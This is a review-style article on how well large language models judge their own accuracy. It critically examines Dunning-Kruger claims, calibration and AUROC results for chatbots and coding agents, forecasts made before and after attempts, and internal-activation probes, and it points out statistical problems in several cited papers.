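Both claims about overestimation concern average confidence minus accuracy. They will be true whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does, which also produces a hard-easy effect. Even models that always reported the same confidence would fit the pattern, but this would not show that the weaker ones had a special problem with self-insight.

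Only the claim that weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones tests Kruger and Dunning's explanation. Poorer evidence alone would be expected to lower a weak model's AUROC, which measures this ability, so the strongest test is whether weak models also use their evidence less well.

### Overestimation by weak models

*The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (Singh, Devkota and colleagues, 2023) is an early study based on very little data. The researchers asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 40 questions and had them rate their confidence on a ten-point scale before and after each answer. GPT-4 rated its confidence above 7 every time but got 15 of the 40 questions wrong. The researchers compared such confident mistakes to the Dunning-Kruger effect, but said their evidence wasn't definitive.

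To test whether weaker models overrate themselves more, we have to compare how often weaker and stronger models make confident mistakes. In one comparison, GPT-4 was the stronger model, but Claude 2's confidence was a much better guide to which of its answers were right. After answering 40 questions, Claude 2 was highly confident in 18 answers, and 14 of those were right. It gave low confidence to another 14, all of which were wrong, so it can't have got more than 22 questions right in total.

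Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, provide far more data. They combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 10,000 yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They also recruited people online to answer ten questions each from a subset of 2,000. The gradient in the table is how many points accuracy falls for each one-point fall in stated confidence.

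| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 | 2.57 |
| GPT-o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 | 2.77 |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 | about 0.5 |

The weakest model was the most overconfident and the strongest was the least, as the first claim predicts. But four of the five models reported average confidence of 94% or 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%, so the differences in overconfidence among those four came almost entirely from accuracy. The least confident model wasn't the weakest. Skill also isn't the only factor in overconfidence, since Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were equally accurate but 7 points apart in overconfidence.

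Michael and colleagues' results on logic puzzles are similar. The four models that were strong at logic were 59 points more accurate than the other seven but only 16 points more confident, so confidence rose by about .27 points for each point of accuracy. The weak models were less confident than the strong ones, as McIntosh and colleagues found in people, but the difference was much too small to match the gap in accuracy.

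*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites another comparison, by Wen and colleagues, in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident on both. This fits the same account, because a small model will be overconfident on both if its accuracy stays below its usual level of confidence even on easy tasks.

### A different meaning of the name

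Sun and colleagues use "Dunning-Kruger effect" to refer to the gradient, which is how many points a model's accuracy falls for each point its confidence falls, rather than to the difference in overconfidence between weak and strong models. When GPT-4o reported 100% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 20 points. Its gradient of 2.57 implies that at 90% confidence it was right only about 54% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 36 points. People became less overconfident as their certainty fell. They were right 81% of the time when completely sure, and 54% of the time when they reported a 50% chance.

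This measure compares a model's more certain answers with its less certain ones, and it doesn't test whether unskilled models overrate themselves. The strongest model, GPT-o1, shows the largest effect, which is the opposite of what Kruger and Dunning described. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* calls the same result an *inverted* Dunning-Kruger pattern.

A steep gradient means that a model uses only a narrow part of the confidence scale, so a small drop in its confidence goes with a large drop in accuracy. This doesn't mean poor self-knowledge either, since anyone who knows the gradient can correct for it. A gradient of 0 would be far worse, because the model's confidence would be useless for finding its mistakes. Sun and colleagues suggest that models can't sense what is missing from their training data, whereas a person who sees an emperor's name may realise that they know little about Rome.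 Their experiment doesn't test this.

Buchanan and Maxwell, in *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?*, use the term "Dunning-Kruger" even more loosely, since they test judgments of word associations rather than of one's own performance. They asked people to estimate how many of 100 students would respond to one word with another, such as "found" in response to "lost", and compared the estimates with word probabilities from BERT and similar older models. They conclude that the models treated many responses as about equally likely and failed to distinguish strong associations from weak ones.

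### Six models and 37 programming languages

The most direct test of the claims about overestimation is *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025). Six models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and GPT-o1, answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 90 questions for Ceylon, a rare language, and 1,000 for most of the common ones.

The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each question using Elo, a chess rating system, counting the preferred question as the winner of a match. They also used a similar system, TrueSkill. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

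The paper reports that weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 rated themselves well above their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. Models were also more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript, where they were well calibrated or underconfident.

For relative confidence, however, the comparison with accuracy makes little sense. The least preferred question always gets 0 and the most preferred gets 1, no matter how good the model is. If the scores average about .5, a model that answered every question correctly would look underconfident by 50 points, and one that got everything wrong would look overconfident by 50. The paper notes that relative confidence makes strong models look underconfident and suggests that absolute confidence misses this, but the scoring method alone would produce that result.

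The statistical tables have more serious problems. If weak models or weak domains go with more overestimation, the correlation between accuracy and overestimation should be negative. The reported correlations are positive:

| | Spearman | p-value | Pearson | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across languages | .775 | 0.000000018 | .640 | 0.00002 |
| Across models | .775 | 0.000000018 | .640 | 0.00002 |

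The sign is positive because overestimation in the tables is absolute confidence minus relative confidence, not confidence minus accuracy, which is the ordinary meaning and the definition in the methods section. A positive correlation therefore means that the two measures of confidence differ more where accuracy is higher. In discussing the table, the researchers write that overestimation is higher for models and languages with better performance, which contradicts the paper's abstract.

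The rows for languages and models are also identical, and the models row can't be right. A p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relation. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, so even a perfect match between two rankings gives a Spearman p-value of about .003 (2 in 720), more than 100,000 times the p-value in the table. A Pearson correlation of .640 with six models would have a p-value of about .17. Both correlations give the published p-values with 37 data points, so the figures for languages probably ended up in the models row by mistake.

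The paper reuses the same correlations as the baseline for an experiment on only eight languages. It reports that training a model on a single language raises the Spearman correlation to .921 and training on all eight raises it to .831, and concludes that specialisation strengthens the effect. These correlations also use absolute minus relative confidence, so they can't support that conclusion.

Absolute confidence may still exceed accuracy by more in rare languages, as the study's charts indicate. That would match Xu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, whose estimate of its score hardly fell on questions that were much harder for it. But a larger gap would show only that confidence changes too little with skill. The study's researchers list a purely statistical effect among the possible explanations.

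### Whether weak models know less about their own mistakes

Weaker models may overrate themselves more, because a strong model's few mistakes may come from borderline questions, to which it can assign low confidence. The opposite is also plausible, because a strong model's mistakes may be near misses that look just like its right answers, while a weak model's mistakes come from questions clearly beyond its ability.

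Cacioli tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Each model answered every question at seven randomness settings, giving 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer, so the models did not have to state a confidence number.

Since meta-d′ doesn't suit open questions, Cacioli used a measure from information theory:

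$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator, entropy, is how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence. The numerator, mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The ratio is 0 if the confidence is no help and 1 if it always reveals whether the answer is right.

The first two versions of the study had a striking result for the trivia questions. The less accurate a model was, the more its confidence revealed about its mistakes, with a perfect inverse rank correlation of −1.00. That would have been the opposite of Kruger and Dunning's explanation. But the program that marked the answers often rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence. Compared with human markers, it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. In July 2026, Cacioli published a third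 version with better marking:

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Information ratio, before and after | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8%, 47.8% | .292, .300 | .847 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7%, 56.0% | .328, .206 | .792 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 54.3%, 58.4% | .276, .263 | .833 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0%, 62.7% | .143, .151 | .760 |

The correction moved Mistral, the wordiest of the four models, from last to third in accuracy and from first to third in self-knowledge. The rank correlation between the two weakened to −.80 on the trivia questions and was .00 on the search questions. Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link. With only four models, a correlation of −.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six.

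These marking errors made Mistral's self-knowledge look better, whereas random errors would have made it look worse. This may be because Mistral's long answers also had low average probabilities. If so, the marking program would have rejected the answers in which Mistral had least confidence, including many correct ones. The improved program still makes errors. When people checked a sample of the answers it rejected, 18.4% were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

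Gemma was the most accurate model on the trivia questions, but its confidence was the least informative. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's trivia answers would have raised Gemma's accuracy by 17.4 points, to 80.1%, and that of the base version of Llama by 26.3 points, to 74.0%. Gemma would still have been ahead because it started with more right answers. On the search questions, Mistral's confidence was the least informative, with a ratio of .085 against Gemma's .108.

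Other comparisons are inconsistent too. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models almost always evaluated their own answers better, which fits Kruger and Dunning's explanation. In Sun and colleagues' data, confidence accounted for 7% or 8% of the variation in correctness for GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Llama 3.1, but only 1% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2. The GPT-3.5 result fits the explanation because that model was very weak, but the Llama 3.2 result does not, because that model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o. In Cacioli's atlas of 33 models, a model's accuracy in a subject was almost unrelated to its AUROC in that subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that discrimination varies by task, domain and model.

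Most of these comparisons also don't show whether weak models use their evidence worse or just have less of it. Servajean and Servajean separated the two for three models. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC on all three of their tasks, but the highest ratio of meta-d′ to d′ on only two. Three models are too few to show a trend, and the researchers acknowledge recent evidence that the ratio isn't fully independent of task performance. Liu and colleagues describe a newer measure, DMC, which is also meant to separate a model's ability to predict its failures from its skill at the task.

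A test like McIntosh and colleagues' would let researchers check whether weak models use their evidence worse, and whether that accounts for any of their extra overconfidence. It would need dozens of models, with one set of two-choice questions to measure each model's skill and another to measure its overestimation and its use of evidence.

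## Predictions before, during and after an attempt

Before an attempt, a model can base its prediction only on the question. During the attempt, it can also use its work so far, including any error messages and failed approaches. Afterwards, it can use the finished answer as well.

Suppose a model solves a certain programming task in six of every ten attempts. From the question alone, the best estimate is 60% every time, because nothing yet separates the six attempts that will work from the four that won't. Once the work begins, the estimate should rise on attempts that are going well and fall on the others. For a forecaster who uses all the evidence correctly, these changes cancel out on average:

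$$E[\,p_{\text{after}} \mid \text{question}\,] = p_{\text{before}}$$

Trying a task should therefore make a well-calibrated forecaster's estimates more spread out without changing their average. An overconfident forecaster's estimates should also spread out, but their average should fall towards the true success rate.

### Chatbots and people on the same five tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave five tasks to chatbots and to people recruited online. Earlier research had found that people's estimates of their own performance are often more accurate after a task than before it. People notice how easily an answer came to them or how unsure they felt, experiences psychologists call mnemonic cues. The researchers doubt that chatbots have anything similar, although a chatbot can learn from text which kinds of question tend to be hard.

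They also distinguish outcomes that nobody can know yet from facts that the person answering doesn't know. Psychologists call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Struggling to remember something is a useful sign of missing knowledge, but it is little help in predicting who will win a game next Sunday.

Two of the tasks involved predicting future events. Over ten weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, 502 people predicted the winners of a week's games, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made one set of predictions a week. On the day before the 2024 Oscars, 106 people picked the winners of nine awards with five nominees each, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did so 15 times each. The people and the models rated their confidence in each pick and then estimated how many of their picks would be right. Each AUROC in this table is calculated from all of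 a group's ratings pooled together.

| Task | Who | Right | Estimated | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | .52 |
| | ChatGPT | 66.4% | 67.1% | .55 |
| | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | .60 |
| Oscars (of 9) | People | 3.65 | 4.29 | .58 |
| | ChatGPT | 5.20 | 5.83 | .75 |
| | Gemini | 6.13 | 6.13 | .58 |

On football, ChatGPT's estimate for a week was wrong by 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 15.7 for a typical person. On the Oscars, Gemini's average estimate was exactly right, but its confidence in a pick was a poor predictor of whether that pick would win. The Oscar figures depend on just nine results, and fifteen runs of one chatbot tend to pick the same favourites, so a single upset could have changed nearly all their scores.

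The other three tasks had answers that already existed. In a drawing game, 164 people had 15 seconds to say what each of 20 rough sketches showed. In a trivia game, 110 people answered 22 questions designed to be hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades. Each chatbot did the drawing task 30 times and each of the other two 100 times. After a short practice round with feedback, the people and chatbots predicted their scores. They then did the task without feedback and estimated how many they had got right.

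| Task | Who | Predicted before | Right | Estimated after | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawings (of 20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 | .79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 | .76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 | .74 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 | .50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 | .57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 | .62 |
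| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 | .65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 | .48 |
| University (of 30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 | .52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 | .54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 | .58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 | .52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 | .54 |

People lowered their estimates after all three tasks. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, quotes Cash's example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and afterwards says 16. Results on the university questions were close to this pattern. On the trivia, however, people's predictions had been about right, and afterwards they thought they had done worse than a coin toss would have. The average error of individual estimates fell clearly only in the drawing game, from 2.95 drawings to 2.36. It fell slightly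 on the university questions and didn't improve on the trivia.

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and still raised its estimate from 10 to 14. ChatGPT recognised 12.5 and raised its estimate from 13 to 16. Both chatbots were also overconfident before the other two tasks, and neither lowered its estimate afterwards. ChatGPT's estimates hardly changed, and Gemini's rose by about two questions each time.

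Claude Sonnet raised its estimate after both tasks, which made it more accurate on the trivia, where it had been underconfident, but less accurate on the university questions. Claude Haiku lowered its estimate both times and became more accurate. Each chatbot's estimate moved in the same direction every time, whether it had started too high or too low. This may be a general tendency of the model rather than a response to how the task had gone, but two or three tasks per chatbot are too few to be sure.

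Overall, the chatbots judged their own performance about as well as people did, or slightly better. Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of the error in estimated scores. The chatbots did better than people in 13, tied in four and did worse in seven. In 28 comparisons of AUROC, the chatbots did better in ten, tied in 14 and did worse in four.

All four AUROC losses came when the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each person and then averaged. Pooling everyone's ratings lowers people's AUROC because they use the scale differently from one another. If a cautious person gives 60% to a right answer and 50% to a wrong one, while a bold person gives 95% and 85%, each has an AUROC of 1. Their pooled AUROC is only .75, because the bold person's wrong answer has a higher rating than the cautious person's right answer. Repeated runs of one chatbot use the scale more consistently, so pooling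 lowers their AUROC less. On football, people's AUROC was .52 when pooled and .62 when averaged over individuals.

The losses also all came from the drawing game and the university questions. Cash and colleagues suggest that people may have an advantage when the problem is missing knowledge, because they can sense that they are struggling, and that this advantage disappears when the question is about future events. They call the idea highly speculative, and the later studies also used newer chatbots. The trivia results don't fit the idea well. Those questions were about existing facts, but people's confidence was no better than random, and three of the four chatbots beat them. Perhaps hardly anyone has a relevant memory to search when asked how many players hit one home run.

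### Learning from failure

Nobody received feedback during the main rounds, so a chatbot's only evidence of failure was its own answers. Barkan and colleagues tested the effect of telling models their results. Their earlier experiment, on 1,140 Python tasks, gave no feedback, and every model was overconfident. In that experiment, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, and AUROC tended to rise, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

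For the contracts experiment, the researchers collected 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They arranged these in sequences of nine, using each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so a model that accepted every contract would succeed half the time. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, had slightly different tasks.) Before each decision, a model could see the earlier contracts, its own code, the results and its total profit. The instructions said that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

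Let $h$ be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones. With $1 for a success and a $1 penalty for a failure, the expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h - f)$$

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract or accepts contracts at random. If it accepts 90% of the solvable tasks and 80% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 5 cents per contract. If it then raises its confidence cut-off and accepts 65% and 35% instead, it earns 15 cents. Its AUROC can stay the same, because raising the cut-off doesn't change how well the model ranks the tasks.

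This is roughly what the successful models did. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't improve. Profits also rose greatly for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so more capable models didn't always learn better.

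Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after eight contracts. Acceptance rates fell much more than forecasts because the models were risk-averse, so a small loss of confidence was enough to make them decline contracts. Most models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and several smaller models became worse. The models that learned from failure mainly became more careful and learned much less about which tasks they would fail.

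### Coding agents at work

A task that takes many steps gives an agent more chances to notice trouble. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or Python code, and had to estimate its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers tested ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately.

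Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident during the attempts, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about the problems. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for just four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

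Early in an attempt, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which raised their AUROC. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, so by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered significantly when they reflected on the work they had submitted.

Kaddour and colleagues found a very different pattern on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder. The average solution changes 107 lines of code in about four files. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with AUROC in brackets.

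| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before starting | 70% (.62) | 99% (.53) | 64% (.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (.53) | 87% (.49) | 58% (.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (.51) | 80% (.64) | 37% (.52) |
| Three-quarters | 47% (.53) | 67% (.64) | 17% (.52) |
| Finished | 73% (.58) | 77% (.51) | 61% (.55) |
| Finished, told to look for bugs | 61% (.55) | 62% (.57) | 47% (.64) |
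| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini's finished work succeeded 22% of the time, but its estimates after finishing averaged 77%. Its estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could barely differ from one task to another.

The models' estimates of their own success fell during the attempt and rose again once it was finished. Claude's went from 64% to 17% and then to 61%, although its success rate was 27%. The drop did little to distinguish failures from successes, because confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more on the successful ones. Gemini's AUROC rose to .64, but this figure is imprecise because Gemini had only 22 successes.

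Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models gained confidence as they worked, while confidence fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues had the agent doing the work judge it, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate run of the same model and told it to look for signs of confusion in a partial record of the work. Unfinished work naturally has gaps, and the reviewer may have treated these as signs of failure. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

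All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before starting than after finishing, but none of the differences is statistically significant. In Kaddour and colleagues' results, calibration worsened only for GPT, whose ECE rose from .35 before the work to .42 after it. Gemini's fell from .77 to .66, and Claude's barely changed. Kaddour and colleagues nevertheless write that estimates were less well calibrated after the work.

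They suspect that plausible code distracts a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before seeing a proposed solution, the model gave a 45% chance of success because it might get the browser engine's exact name for the setting wrong. After reading a tidy-looking solution, which in fact failed, it gave 82%.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model. For GPT, it lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so it didn't make the reviewer better at finding failures. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on the bad solutions, though the differences could be due to chance.

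A preference for their own work can't explain the models' overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can have a high AUROC just by telling hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separates these abilities by having an agent attempt each task several times. Comparing the agent's confidence across tasks tests whether it knows which ones are hard, while comparing its confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task tests whether it can tell how the current attempt is going.

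The number of steps taken can also be misleading, because successful attempts often end early and late steps tend to come from failures. Hathidara used recordings of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three simulated settings that included household tasks and online shopping. The model's confidence at each step had AUROCs of .52, .58 and .46, close to guessing. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached .79, .86 and .80. A model that became slightly less confident at every step, whatever happened, could therefore appear to predict its success well.

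Hathidara then trained the model to predict the final outcome. After training, it could identify from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it still had difficulty distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The Barkan and Kaddour studies scored only one attempt per task for each model, so their AUROC values can't separate these two abilities.

### Short questions before and after answering

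Confidence stated after answering looks more reliable on shorter questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models on questions about facts, logic and mathematics. Each model estimated its chance of success, answered the question, and then rated its answer. Kale balanced the samples so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. This table shows AUROC before and after answering.

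| | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | .57, .61 | .68, .69 | .72, .75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .66, .70 | .77, .70 | .50, .79 |
| Five open models (average) | .61, .66 | .55, .59 | .59, .62 |

With seven models and three subjects, there are 21 before-and-after pairs. AUROC rose in 20 of them, and ECE fell in 19. Most of the improvements were small.

Kale concludes that answering helps most in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that weren't visible in the question. But this pattern comes almost entirely from Claude, whose AUROC in mathematics rose from chance level to .79. GPT-5.4 gained only .03, and the open models gained less in mathematics than in the other two subjects.

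Kale also trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Kale could use them only on the open models, whose activations were accessible. When the probes used activations from after the answer instead of before it, their AUROC rose from .63 to .72 in logic, from .70 to .76 on facts, and least in mathematics, from .63 to .67.

Some of the information in the later activations could be predicted from the earlier ones. Kale trained another classifier on the earlier activations to predict the later probe's output. Judging by the average AUROCs, this classifier recovered more than half of the gain in every subject. Kale reports 66% for facts, 59% for logic and 32% for mathematics. These figures don't follow from the average AUROCs, but they may be averages of percentages calculated separately for each model.

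### A second set of results for GPT-5.4 and Claude

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) again reports results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the figures match those in the July paper to two decimal places. This includes the mathematics results, although the July paper describes school and competition problems and the October paper describes questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence, not as a study and its replication.

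The two papers also differ on logic. In the July paper, Claude's ECE fell from .34 to .27 after it answered, but in the October paper it rose from .34 to .47. The October figure is more believable because that paper also gives a Brier score of .456 for these ratings. Always saying 50% would score .25, and a model with an average calibration gap of only 27 points would be unlikely to do so much worse. Claude's AUROC in logic fell in both papers, so reasoning through a puzzle seems to have made its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

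Claude's large gain in mathematics may have another explanation. The October paper limits every answer to 450 tokens, or roughly 350 words, so long solutions could have been cut off before they reached a result. A model shown an unfinished solution has an obvious reason to rate it low. If many solutions were cut off, Claude's higher AUROC partly reflects its ability to recognize incomplete answers.

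Kale also had two people classify 200 wrong answers. Confidence was highest when the model had made something up, and it fell only from 84% before answering to 76% afterwards, not nearly enough to warn a user.

Answering first improved calibration more on 201 Marathi-language questions about local events in the Indian state of Maharashtra than on trivia. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from .42 to .29 and Claude's from .38 to .26, whereas on trivia neither changed by more than .01. So the benefit doesn't depend only on whether a question needs facts or reasoning. It may be larger when a model is initially very overconfident about facts it doesn't know.

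### When trying a task helps

These studies seem to disagree about whether an attempt improves a model's forecasts, partly because they measured different things. Cash and colleagues had chatbots estimate a total score, and that estimate can become less accurate even if the model gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Kale asked about one answer at a time and found small gains in AUROC. Xu and colleagues found that asking for confidence without an answer reduced calibration error, but in that condition they also used totals, each for a set of ten questions.

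Newer models don't fully explain Kale's better results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more recent than the chatbots in the other two studies, but Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, also improved after answering.

Length matters as well. A model can reread a short answer in full, while a change to a large program has many places for a mistake to hide. Suppose a change has 20 parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

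$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

A model that reviews an attempt part by part will find almost all of the parts convincing, and if it bases its estimate on that impression, it will be badly overconfident about the whole. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, but after reading the finished code it estimated a 73% chance of success on average.

Running the code could reveal some of these mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read files but not run anything, which may be why seeing the finished work helped so little. Barkan and colleagues' agents could run code, and four of the ten became significantly better at predicting success. The Sonnet models could also run code, but they grew more overconfident. An agent may write a test for the case it thought of, pass it, and gain confidence, even though the official tests cover other cases. No study here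 compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without the ability to run code, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Running the official tests shows whether a coding task was solved, but an agent that has to forecast its success before seeing the results can't use them. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for those results. Before any work began, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

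## What a model's internal states reveal about coming success

A model's internal states may contain better information about its chances of success than the estimates it states. Researchers can look for that information in an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, without asking the model anything. They usually use probes, such as the classifiers Kale trained on activations from before and after an answer.

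### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 activations per token. The activations at the last token of a question can contain information from the whole question because the model combines information from earlier tokens.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave a model thousands of questions and recorded its activations at the last token of each question, before it had written anything. Then they let the model answer, and labelled each question by whether the answer was right. They averaged the activations over the questions it got right and over those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

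$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

The result $w$ is a direction in the space of activations. For a new question with activations $h$, the score is the distance along this direction from the midpoint $m$ between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - m)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A high score predicts success. The score isn't a probability, so the researchers judged it mainly by its AUROC, on questions they had not used for training.

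How well a probe appears to predict success depends heavily on the test questions. A probe uses thousands of numbers from inside the model, so it can find some pattern in almost any training set. Testing it on new questions from the same source exposes patterns that arose by chance, but not shortcuts. For example, if a model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe can score well on a mixed quiz just by recognising geography questions. That shortcut is less likely to work on very different questions.

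Even a probe that passes shows only that the activations contain information related to success. The model may not use that information when it answers or states its confidence. The information may also be about the question rather than the model, in which case another model could get it by reading the same question.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found each model's direction using trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to five other question sets. For comparison, they asked the models to state their chance of success. They also trained a predictor on the wording of the trivia questions, as summarised by a separate OpenAI text model, and on which ones each model had got right. This table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models, with the probe's range in the third column.

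| Questions | Probe | Range | Wording only | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | .78 | .73–.83 | .81 | .57 |
| Which country a city is in | .84 | .73–.88 | .68 | .63 |
| Birth years of notable people | .75 | .68–.83 | .66 | .58 |
| Olympic gold medals | .66 | .59–.77 | .61 | .55 |
| Simple arithmetic | .83 | .78–.86 | .44 | .61 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | .56 | .50–.60 | .57 | .54 |

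The probe trained on trivia questions also predicted success well on questions about cities and birth years, where the wording-only predictor lost much of its predictive power. The probe was also much better than stated confidence, with a few exceptions. In arithmetic, for example, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of .91, against .84 for the probe.

The direction takes very little data to find. About 160 trivia questions gave a usable one, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540.

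The probe performed close to chance on the word problems, and the researchers conclude that factual and mathematical correctness may depend on different internal signals. But it worked on simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?"), so the failure doesn't extend to all math. Models may retrieve the answers to easy sums much as they retrieve facts, while a word problem takes several steps.

The trivia probe fails partly because it doesn't transfer to mathematics, where the model's internal states also carry a signal of coming success. A probe trained on the word problems themselves classified them with about 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on mathematics and coding problems, and these predicted success before the model had written anything. The difficulty they tracked differed from human ratings of difficulty and changed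 with the method used to generate the answers.

The six models also solved only 11% to 44% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, which suggests that the prompts led them to answer without much working. The result may not hold for models that reason before answering.

Some models replied "I don't know" even when urged to answer. Those questions scored at the far negative end of the direction, below most of the questions that the models answered incorrectly. The researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they looked for the direction, which partly explains the low scores but not why they were lower than those of other failures. The researchers suggest that the direction may reflect something like confidence, and that a model admits ignorance only when its confidence is very low. Individual cases fit this interpretation. Among the questions Mistral 7B got right, those about the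 birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest.

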